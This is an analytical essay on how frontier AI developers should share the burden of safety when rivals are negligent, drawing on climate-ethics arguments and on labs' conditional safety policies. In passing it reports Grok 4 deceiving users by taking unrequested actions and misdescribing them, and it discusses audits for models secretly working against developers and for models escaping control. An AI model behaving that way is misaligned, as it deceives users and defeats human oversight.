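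Producing research and testing tools is a best-shot good, while using them is close to a weakest-link good. One good method is enough for the whole industry, so it makes little sense to split the work of building it among ten companies. But companies have little reason to pay for ideas that rivals can copy, as the economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) applies his point to AI safety and proposes requiring each leading developer to release a small model derived from its large one, so that outside researchers can develop safety methods that carry over to the large model. According to the paper, this would cost a developer little more than one extra training run. The proposal's benefits depend on how well methods developed on a small model work on a large one.

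Some warnings can reduce the danger from a rival's model without the rival's cooperation. If the careful developer discovers that AI models can break into a widely used program, it can tell the people who maintain the program. Once they fix it and users install the fix, the program is safer from the rival's model as well. Taking carbon dioxide out of the air likewise works without the polluter's cooperation. Such warnings help only against dangers that someone other than the rival can block.

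### Two developers and two risks

Suppose that over some period the careful developer's model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and the rival's has a 20% chance, and that the two risks are independent. The chance that neither model causes a disaster is then 0.98 × 0.80, or 78.4%, so the chance that at least one does is 21.6%.

| | Careful developer's risk | Rival's risk | Joint risk |
|---|---|---|---|
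| At the start | 2% | 20% | 21.6% |
| Careful developer halves its own risk | 1% | 20% | 20.8% |
| Careful developer eliminates its own risk | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Rival adopts a shared tool that halves its risk | 2% | 10% | 11.8% |

Even if the careful developer eliminated the risk from its own model, people would still face a 20% risk from the rival's. A shared tool that halves the rival's risk would lower the joint risk by 9.8 percentage points if the rival adopted it, about twelve times the 0.8 points from halving the careful developer's own risk. If the chance of adoption is *q*, the tool lowers the joint risk by 9.8*q* points on average, which is more than 0.8 when *q* is above about 8%. A tool that the rival will probably ignore can therefore be the better use of the same money.

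Joint safety in this example is not a pure weakest-link good, because the careful developer's improvement still helps a little. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) uses the term "weaker-link" for goods that lie between summation and the weakest-link extreme. Removing one percentage point from the careful developer's risk lowers the joint risk by 0.8 points, and removing one from the rival's lowers it by 0.98, so the reductions come close to adding up. But the careful developer has only 2 points to remove. A state that emits 2 units when 20 units of cuts are missing has a similar problem, but it could pay for cuts elsewhere, while the careful developer can't make its rival's model safer unless the rival lets it.

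The invented figures matter less than the assumptions behind them. If both models share a flaw, so that the careful developer's model fails only when the rival's does, the joint risk is 20% whether or not the careful developer halves its own risk. The number of careful developers also matters. With nine of them at 2% each and one rival at 20%, the joint risk is 33.3%, and it falls to 26.9% if all nine halve their own. Careful developers' safeguards on their own models therefore matter more in a crowded industry, though the one negligent company still accounts for most of the remaining risk.

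### What competitors have taken up

Everything in the calculation turns on *q*, and there are a few recent cases to judge it by.

Google DeepMind's SynthID puts an invisible watermark in AI-generated images, audio and video. OpenAI, one of Google's main competitors, has adopted it for images from ChatGPT and its other services, partly because ordinary labels in a file can disappear when someone resizes or screenshots the image. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) also lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA as partners. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that Google opened its detector to the public in October 2026, and that it could read marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow.

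So a developer's safety tool can spread to its rivals. But The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* notes that OpenAI's measures don't affect images from other companies' tools. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, adds that a clean scan can't prove that a human made the file. A forger can pick a generator that leaves no mark. Watermarks also take little effort to add, which makes rivals more likely to adopt them. Regulation may explain some of the uptake too, since Google listed its partners in a post about signing an EU code on labelling AI content.

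A developer can test its rivals' models without their agreement, as Anthropic has done with Petri, a set of alignment tests it released in October 2025. One AI model puts the model under test through invented situations, and another scores how it behaved. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), researchers ran each model through 181 scenarios twice, with a different AI model conducting the test each time, and had models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI score the results. xAI's Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. It took actions nobody had asked for and misdescribed them when questioned.

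Anthropic could find this out without xAI's permission, but only xAI could retrain Grok. Publishing the result could still put pressure on xAI. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that companies underinvest in safety when customers can't tell how safe a product is, and a public comparison helps customers judge. The comparison is weaker evidence when a competitor runs it, especially since one of Anthropic's models came out among the best. Anthropic has since handed Petri to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs, so that people across the industry will regard it as neutral. In the announcement, Anthropic names the UK's AI Security Institute as an outside user but doesn't name any rival developer, so the announcement gives little reason to raise *q*.

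A more demanding practice has spread in a weaker form. Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and on September 12, 2026 Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the voluntary programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge. One of the four organisations, Apollo Research, was to spend four months checking whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against their developers. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, Apollo's head of research now says that OpenAI has narrowed the work to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation.

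Published safety policies also spread, from the first few in September 2023 to twelve companies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). An 8% chance of adoption therefore seems easy to reach when a cheap tool is offered to a large, visible company, but it may be harder to reach with a developer that sees no problem to solve. *Unmitigated?* (2026) compared the risks that companies acknowledge with those that experts hold them responsible for, and found no apparent relationship. The companies that most need a tool may be the least likely to look for one, and the Singapore Consensus's remark about preventable incidents suggests that many useful methods already go unused.

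### A share without a budget

The carbon budget sets a total to divide among states, so a state can tell when it is doing more than its fair share. Nobody has set a budget for AI risk, so there is no total to divide and no figure from which to calculate Murphy's limit on what compliers must bear.

Saeri and colleagues come closest to offering a principle. They define responsibility for a risk by who is able to address it, who ought to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. Two of these criteria resemble the ability-to-pay and polluter-pays principles. The experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. But they rated whole groups, so their ratings can't be used to compare Google's responsibility with xAI's.

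Shares do make sense for a particular project. If ten developers all need a testing tool that costs €50 million, and they are about equally rich and equally dangerous, each should pay €5 million. A developer that pays for the whole tool has covered €45 million of the others' shares.

For safeguards, a standard of care works better than a share of a total burden. Each developer would have to keep the risk from its own model below some level, whatever the others did. This is close to Shue's later view that a state's task is to end its own contribution to the harm, and it gives the careful developer a clear minimum duty. That developer might not be meeting the standard either. If the right standard were 1%, the company at 2% would also fall short, and it would have to fix that before any of its work counted as extra.

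### Adding to the danger

On Shue's 1994 account, a state that stays within its fair share of emissions wrongs nobody, so its extra cuts prevent a harm that other states are causing. This is harder to say of the careful developer, because it adds some risk itself. Without it, the joint risk in the example would be 20% instead of 21.6%. To cancel the risk it adds, it has to bring the rival's risk down from 20% to about 18.4%. If its presence also makes the rival hurry, it has to offset the risk from that too.

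People have to emit something to live, which gives everyone a claim to part of the carbon budget. It is much harder to justify a claim to expose strangers to a 2% risk of disaster. A developer could answer that its models will also help to cure diseases, or that the world is safer with a careful company among the leaders. The first answer would be stronger if the people at risk had agreed to the bargain. The second is empirical, and in the example it is true only if the developer lowers the rival's risk by enough to outweigh the risk it adds.

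Individuals also face a version of this choice. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith considers whether people who worry about AI safety should work at the companies building AI, as he was about to do.

All this makes the case for extra effort stronger for the careful developer than for France. Miller thinks nobody may force an agent to do the shirkers' work, but a developer that shares its tools with rivals may partly be making up for danger it created. To that extent it owes this help, and others could reasonably insist on it.

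### Irreversible harm and the cost of preventing it

Schwenkenbecher's fourth premise is that the defaulters can't repair the harm by complying later. A company can easily repair some harm from AI, for example by withdrawing a faulty chatbot and compensating its users, but it can't undo a death from an engineered virus. It also can't recall a model after publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone may have kept a copy.

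Irreversibility gives willing states a reason to make the missing emission cuts themselves, but with AI it makes the missing work more urgent without enabling anyone else to do it. It therefore favours efforts that don't depend on the rival, such as getting vulnerable software repaired, over a tool that the rival might adopt in two years.

Shue would also ask whether scientists understand how the disaster could happen and can see that the conditions for it are building up. That seems true of AI-assisted cyberattacks but is more open to dispute for a model that escapes human control. A developer that doubts the danger of such an escape will deny that it has to do anything to prevent it.

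On cost, the careful developer is better off than France, whose burden grows with every state that defaults. A testing tool costs roughly €50 million whether one rival is negligent or eight are, because copying it is nearly free. Much of the complaint about unfairness therefore doesn't apply to shared tools and research.

Careful developers also benefit when a negligent rival becomes safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that one careless developer could devastate the whole industry, as the Three Mile Island accident did to nuclear power. Suppose a disaster at the rival would cost a careful developer €20 billion in lost business. If a tool would cut the risk of disaster by 10 percentage points, and the rival has a one-in-ten chance of adopting it, the tool is worth about €200 million to the careful developer. The developer should therefore pay €50 million for it out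 of self-interest. But every other careful developer would benefit too and would prefer that someone else paid, which is the weakness Hirshleifer found in best-shot goods. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that even companies that mean to put safety first face pressure from shareholders to cut corners.

### Slowing down

A careful developer could also do less of what creates the danger, by delaying a model or refusing certain customers. This is the closest equivalent of an emission cut, but it can also cause leakage, because the customers may go to the rival. *Someone Else Will* (2026), a critical blog post, describes an example. Anthropic refused to give up certain terms in its dealings with the American government, and the government banned Anthropic's products from federal use. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon.

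Carbon leakage exceeds 100% only if foreign plants are dirtier than the ones that closed, and the negligent rival is by definition more dangerous than the careful developer. In the example, the careful developer lowers the joint risk by 1.6 percentage points if it stops altogether and none of its customers move to the rival. Suppose the two companies start with the same number of customers and each company's risk is proportional to its number of customers. If 8% of the careful developer's customers move to the rival, the rival's risk rises by 1.6 points, which cancels the reduction. If half move, the joint risk rises to 30%.

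That assumption is crude, since a dangerous model may be just as dangerous with half the customers. The pause could also lower the rival's risk. With nobody close behind it, the rival might take more time over testing, and a drop in risk from 20% to 15% would do a lot of good. Nobody knows which effect is larger. The fear of handing influence to a rival is reasonable, but a company that profits from staying in the race has an obvious motive to exaggerate it.

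A rival's behaviour also depends on how dangerous it believes racing to be. A state that goes on polluting while others cut saves some money, but a developer that races while others hold back may hope to win a large part of the economy. *Why AGI is not like climate change* argues that the racer gets this prize only if it can control what it builds, and that racing makes control less likely. Suppose a company values winning the race alone at 4, a world in which everyone holds back at 3, and losing control at 1. If racing alone carries a chance *p* of losing control, it is worth 4 − 3*p* on average, which is less than 3 when *p* is above one third. A company that believed *p* was that high would rather hold back, provided that the others did too. Good evidence about the danger could therefore change a rival's behaviour without any appeal to fairness. Such evidence is a best-shot good, and a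 careful developer is well placed to supply it.

### Careful developers or regulators

Those who think careful developers owe more can adapt most of Schwenkenbecher's argument. These companies have the skills and the money, some of the harm is irreversible, sharing is a small burden for them, and they help to create the danger. But her premise that extra effort reduces the harm whatever the defaulters do fails, at least for safeguards on one's own model. The argument still supports a duty to share research, tools and warnings in a form that rivals will use, as Anthropic tried to do when it gave Petri away. A careful developer would therefore be wrong to put all its effort into cutting its own risk from 2% to 1% instead.

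Juvshik draws a different conclusion from the comparison with climate change. He argues that where goodwill isn't enough to stop free-riding, somebody has to enforce rules, with large fines and the power to shut down experiments. The two-developer example supports him, because when most of the danger comes from one company, it makes sense to act on that company, and a regulator can do so without its consent.

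Varian argues that, for a weakest-link good, a court should set a standard of due care and make a company pay for the harm to others only if it fell below that standard. Making companies pay for every failure regardless of fault isn't enough. Suppose that further testing would cost the rival €10 million and lower the chance of an accident by one percentage point, and that an accident would cost the rival €500 million and everyone else €2 billion. If the rival bears only its own losses, testing saves it €5 million on average, so it doesn't test. If it must also pay for the harm to others, testing saves it €25 million on average, so it does. Miller should like this rule, because it makes the company that neglected the work pay for it.

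No company could pay for a million deaths, though, so a rule that applies only after the harm comes too late for the worst cases. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes a case for requiring insurance and suggests that a mandate could raise developers' profits by preventing a disaster that turns the public against them. It also points out that good intentions wouldn't remove the problem. If five well-meaning developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous method safe to release, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them releases it. None of them is negligent, and the remedy is for them to decide together or for someone else to decide for them.

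Badly designed regulation can make an AI product less safe than no regulation would, according to a model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025). In the model, one company builds a general system and a specialist adapts it for customers. If the regulator sets a low safety threshold for the specialist alone, the general developer can invest less in safety, knowing that the specialist has to reach the threshold anyway.

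A regulator's authority also ends at its border. Juvshik notes that if the United States regulated its developers, China and Japan could carry on with their own programmes. The weakest-link problem would then recur between states, and the Paris Agreement shows how little enforcement states will accept. A government with a large market could bar foreign models that haven't passed its tests, somewhat as the EU charges for carbon at its border, but that wouldn't stop a company from building a dangerous model in its own country.

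The two views conflict less than they seem to. In his later work, Caney argues that agents with influence have a duty to get others to comply, and a leading AI developer has more influence over legislators than most campaigners do. It can show that a safety standard is achievable by meeting it, and then support a law that holds its rivals to the same standard. If it lobbies against that law because compliance would reduce its sales, it can hardly claim that it has no influence over its rival's negligence.

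## AI developers' safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy on catastrophic risks from their models, and each policy leaves the company some freedom to do less if a rival is less careful. The companies argue that one company's precautions may achieve little if others don't take them too. They don't say that doing more than their rivals would be unfair, so Murphy's and Miller's arguments are of little use to them.

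A developer doesn't have to make up for a rival's negligence, but it must at least keep its own model's risk acceptable whatever its rivals do, and must not build or release the model if it can't.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require, and committed Anthropic to pausing if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, which took effect on 14 May 2025, still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". This comes close to stating the minimum duty, but a footnote allowed Anthropic to consider lowering its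 safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, gives the reasons. The danger to people depends on what all developers do. If one developer pauses while the others carry on without strong protections, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused.

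Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Changing a promise early has some merit, because a company that expects to break its word in a crisis should admit it beforehand. But Anthropic could have kept the promise to pause and written a narrow exception for the situation it feared, like the one in the old footnote.

### What Anthropic will do alone

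In its new policy, Anthropic lists what it plans to do by itself about each of four dangerous capabilities, alongside a more ambitious recommendation for all frontier developers. Two of the capabilities show how far the plan and the recommendation can differ.

| What the models can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its present protections or better ones, such as filters on dangerous requests and controls against theft | Make a strong argument that neither users nor thieves will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
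| Do the work of a large team of top AI researchers | Research on much stronger security, logs of all critical development work, systematic tests of the model's behaviour, and published risk reports | Make a strong argument that even the best-resourced states and the company's own staff can't misuse the model, and that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself |

Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation for the weapons whatever others do. It makes no such forecast for automated research, and says that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about AI this advanced. Its plan therefore differs most from the recommendation on automated research, where it expects all the other dangers to develop fastest.

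The recommendations describe what each developer would have to do for catastrophic risk to stay low across the industry, which is very nearly the definition of a fair share. Anthropic says it can't promise to do this much unless others do it too. The policy therefore allows it to refuse to do even its fair share until others have done theirs, and Shue condemned states for that kind of refusal.

One of Anthropic's recommendations goes beyond a developer's fair share. Anthropic says that a developer's security should be good enough to stop the strongest thief who isn't bound by a credible safety regime, and that developers inside such a regime needn't guard their models against each other. Each careful developer therefore needs more security when more companies and states stay outside. That additional security is a way of taking up the slack, so Anthropic could decline to pay for all of it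 without breaching the minimum duty. But a developer should be able to show that its model won't cause a catastrophe by itself, and careless rivals don't change what it has to show.

Anthropic has made it somewhat harder to excuse its own risks by pointing to those of other companies. If it judges the danger from the whole industry to be high and goes ahead partly because its own models add relatively little, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, explain the benefits, and report what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve. Anthropic has also promised to admit when one of its models poses a significant absolute risk. These are good rules for making an honest decision, but they do not limit the risk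 the company may accept.

### One careless rival is enough

In an appendix, Anthropic makes three conditional commitments. Two of them apply only to models that pass its threshold for automating AI research.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own protections match or exceed theirs. If a single competitor introduces a much better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could afford, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

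Anthropic promises to wait if it has a clear lead or if all its close rivals are careful. It makes no promise to wait when a careless rival is close, which is the case that matters most for partial compliance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a clear lead will be unusual. The second promise requires evidence about all the relevant competitors and no longer applies if even one of them is negligent. It resembles a pledge by one of the ten states to cut its 10 units only if the other nine cut theirs. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which is a much weaker commitment than a promise to pause.

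Anthropic also decides when its models have passed the threshold, and it has revised the definition twice since February. Under the July revision, AI that makes research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be doesn't count if overall progress is only steady because other things have slowed down. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement. The definition could soon matter. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the nonprofit METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. That estimate doesn't show that Anthropic has reached the threshold, which involves a doubling of the overall rate of progress, measured against the fastest sustained rate before AI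 contributed much.

### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI put a clause about rivals into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and in 2026 OpenAI described the framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust our requirements". Before doing so, it would have to meet four conditions:

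- confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's

Fortune (2025) reported immediate criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. The clause clearly allows OpenAI to fall below a standard that it set for itself and would otherwise consider necessary. Whether this breaches the minimum duty depends mostly on the condition about overall risk.

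A developer can easily stay more protective than a negligent rival. In the two-developer example, the careful developer could let its own risk rise from 2% to 15% and still be safer than its rival, whose risk is 20%, but the joint risk would rise from 21.6% to 32%. Only the condition about overall risk rules this out.

OpenAI could meet that condition fairly often for misuse, but rarely if ever for loss of control. If a rival's model will give anyone a recipe for a weapon, a determined attacker who is refused by OpenAI's model will use the rival's. OpenAI's refusal may then protect almost nobody, and dropping it would add little to the danger. But if a rival's model escapes its developer's control, a second uncontrolled model from OpenAI would still add another chance of disaster, whatever the first one does.

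Much also depends on what counts as a meaningful increase. If five careful developers each carry a 2% risk and one rival carries a 20% risk, the joint risk is 27.7%. Each of the five could let its own risk rise to 3% and say, correctly, that this adds only about 0.7 percentage points. If all five do it, the joint risk rises to 31.3%. A state makes the same mistake when it drops one unit of cuts because one unit hardly matters. OpenAI could avoid this mistake by asking what would happen if every careful developer made the same adjustment.

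### Google DeepMind's recommendation to everyone

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework presents some protections as recommendations for the whole industry. Google reasons that they would reduce the risk to society only if all relevant developers provided similar protections, and it warns that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others do the same.

The idea that a precaution does less good when rivals don't take it fits the protection of model weights fairly well. If thieves can steal an equally capable model from a company with poor security, Google's security protects society much less, though it still protects Google. The idea fits other precautions less well. Google can check whether its own model deceives its operators, and the check is useful whether or not xAI does the same.

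Google's clause is also looser than OpenAI's. OpenAI can relax its safeguards only after a rival releases a dangerous system, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than that rival's. Google sets no comparable conditions, and its clause covers protections it hasn't yet adopted, so people might not notice if it decided against one. On a generous reading, the clause only lets Google avoid spending money on precautions that wouldn't work unless other developers took them too, but taken literally, it would let Google do less than its fair share because others had done less than theirs.

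### Whether pausing alone is useless

A state may be justified in doing less than its share if its contribution is useless without the others', or if doing less works as a sanction against states that fail to do theirs.

Anthropic's defence is a version of the arch argument, that doing one's part when others don't is as useless as adding a stone to a broken arch. Anthropic also fears that pausing alone would make matters worse.

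Suppose the careful developer's next model carries a 5% risk of disaster, the acceptable level is 1%, and the rival's risk is still 20%. If the careful developer goes ahead, the joint risk is 24%. If it pauses and nothing else changes, the joint risk is 20%. Going ahead is safer only if the developer's presence at the frontier lowers the rival's risk by at least 4.2 percentage points, to 15.8%, which would bring the joint risk down to 20%.

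A leading developer's influence could be worth that much. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls his company's strategy a "race to the top", in which it makes safety something that AI companies compete on. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to that September essay's argument for slowing down. They might have given less attention to the head of a company two years behind. But agreeing with an essay takes little effort, and is very little evidence of whether either company has reduced its risk by four percentage points or by none.

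The argument also sets no obvious limit on how much risk a developer may take. If the careful developer's own risk were 10%, its influence would have to keep the rival's risk about 9 points lower, and at 15% about 14 points lower. A company can always claim slightly more influence than it needs, and the claim is hard to disprove. A developer that relies on the argument should therefore say in advance how much risk it would accept to stay in the race. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. This is a limit of a sort, but Anthropic itself judges when it has been reached.

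Anthropic has now slowed down alone. On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it). No incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if the work hasn't gone well enough by January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day.

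The share price is weak evidence, since investors may have had other reasons to buy, and a six-week delay is much easier to survive than a year-long one. Still, the company doesn't seem to lose its influence as soon as it waits. Anthropic gave up the general promise, although the arch argument doesn't hold for every pause and may hold only for a long one with a reckless rival close behind.

### Whether a conditional promise puts pressure on rivals

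The sanction argument gives even weaker support to the three clauses as they stand. A rival that skimps on safety won't suffer much if Anthropic or OpenAI skimps too, and may welcome the damage to a competitor's reputation. The extra risk would fall on people who have done nothing wrong. None of the companies presents its clause as a punishment.

A conditional commitment can change a rival's behaviour in a better way, though, by removing the rival's reason to race. Suppose again that a company values winning the race alone at 4, mutual restraint at 3 and losing control at 1. If racing alone carries a 20% chance of losing control, it is worth 3.4 on average, which is more than mutual restraint, so the company will race against a competitor that has promised to hold back whatever happens. Suppose instead that the competitor will hold back only if the company does, and that a race between them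 is worth 2 to each. Racing is now worth less to the company than mutual restraint, so it holds back.

The best argument for Anthropic's appendix is that a promise to match careful rivals gives them a reason to be careful, whereas an unconditional promise to pause lets a rival get ahead. Anthropic hopes its commitments will help avoid an "inadvertent 'race to the bottom'" if other developers also show that they put safety first.

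But Anthropic's promise to match its rivals' caution has to be clear enough for them to rely on it. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions hold and will then use its judgement, so a rival that spends a year on safety can't be sure that Anthropic will notice. The promise also requires every relevant competitor to be careful, so OpenAI could do everything right and still get nothing in return because xAI or a Chinese laboratory was careless. A separate offer to each rival, such as "we will wait two months if you do", would give each a better reason to accept.

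Shue's objection to using owed cuts as leverage also limits what an AI developer may bargain with. Anthropic may offer a longer delay than it owes if Google does the same. But it may not offer to keep its own model tolerably safe only if Google does too, because it owes this to the people at risk whatever Google does.

### The statement against Anthropic

Many critics thought Anthropic had already gone too far. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", that it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and that it "is not a safe AI company". *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl,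 the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the Center's charges that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Anthropic did change its commitments, as charged, but "quietly" is unfair because the company explained the change on the opening pages of its policy. The lobbying charge may be the most damaging if it is true. Anthropic's whole defence is that safety at this level needs rules for everyone, and the company lists advocacy in its policy as one of the things it will do instead of promising to act alone. A company that argues this way has a stronger duty than most to support such rules.

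The statement criticises Anthropic more than its rivals because, its organisers say, only Anthropic sells itself as the safety company. That is a good reason to hold Anthropic to its word, but not to think its models are more dangerous than those of OpenAI or Google, whose commitments also include clauses that depend on what rivals do. If the companies that promise most are criticised most when they fall short, others may learn to promise less, as a state under the Paris Agreement may learn to pledge only what it was going to do anyway.

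Amodei's essay, which appeared twelve days after the statement, did not restore the old commitment. He still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because everyone would lose the benefits. He proposed laws that would require independent testing and block developers from training or releasing very capable models unless safety improves to match. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

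To slow down AI self-improvement, Nolan writes, Amodei would have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. If 60 to 90 days is what every developer owes, Anthropic is doing about a sixth to a quarter of its share until the others join in. Australia similarly pledged to cut emissions by 5% alone and by 25% as part of a global deal. Anthropic can answer that nobody has tried such a wait before, and that two weeks will show whether it works. That is a fair answer for a first trial, but it will be less convincing after the third or fourth model.

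Karpf rejects the assumption that Anthropic should set the pace. He grants that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

### The White House accord and the Paris Agreement

The American government has so far relied on voluntary promises. In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord had no deadlines at first, but on 3 December the companies agreed to several (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the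 safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

| | Paris Agreement | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the terms | States agreed the treaty together, and each sets its own pledge | The companies and the White House agreed the steps, and the standards are internal to each company |
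| Common goal | A limit on warming | No agreed limit on risk |
| Who reviews | A stocktake of collective progress, and a committee that can't judge what a pledge contains | The company's own team, an auditor it hires, and a committee of its board |
| What happens on breach | The committee may not punish | The commitments are voluntary |
| Who covers a shortfall | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular |

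The accord is stricter than the Paris Agreement in some ways. Its deadlines are weeks away rather than years, and an auditor with access to a company's records may learn more about it than the Paris committee can learn about a state. Because all six companies must take the same steps, the accord could also improve safety at the least careful one, which extra care at Anthropic can't do.

But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire one on 31 December and comply for years without a completed audit. The controls are supposed to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That is a useful aim, but if each company sets its own minimum standard, the company that cares least can set the lowest one. The Paris Agreement has the same weakness,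 but anyone can add up its pledges and compare the total with a temperature goal, while nobody can add up six sets of internal standards to work out how much risk is left.

The accord also includes fewer of the important actors than the Paris Agreement does. Its six signatories do not include Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones. So even if all six signatories comply fully, Anthropic may still lack the evidence about "all competitors" that its promise to match them requires.

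Good audits could have the side effect of helping some developers justify weaker safeguards. Suppose that in 2027 an auditor finds that one of the six companies has released a dangerous model without proper safeguards. Customers and legislators could use the finding to put pressure on that company. But it would also help give OpenAI the rigorous confirmation it needs before it can relax its own requirements, and Google a reason to hold back protections that it had been waiting for others to adopt. Most rich states' Paris pledges no longer contain conditions that could have this effect.

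The White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A binding version could require each company to keep its safeguards regardless of what an audit finds at a competitor, and it could penalise the competitor directly. Amodei wants any federal law to set minimum requirements that states can add to. If Congress passed such a law, a careful developer would have much less reason to make its safeguards depend on its rivals, at least the American ones.
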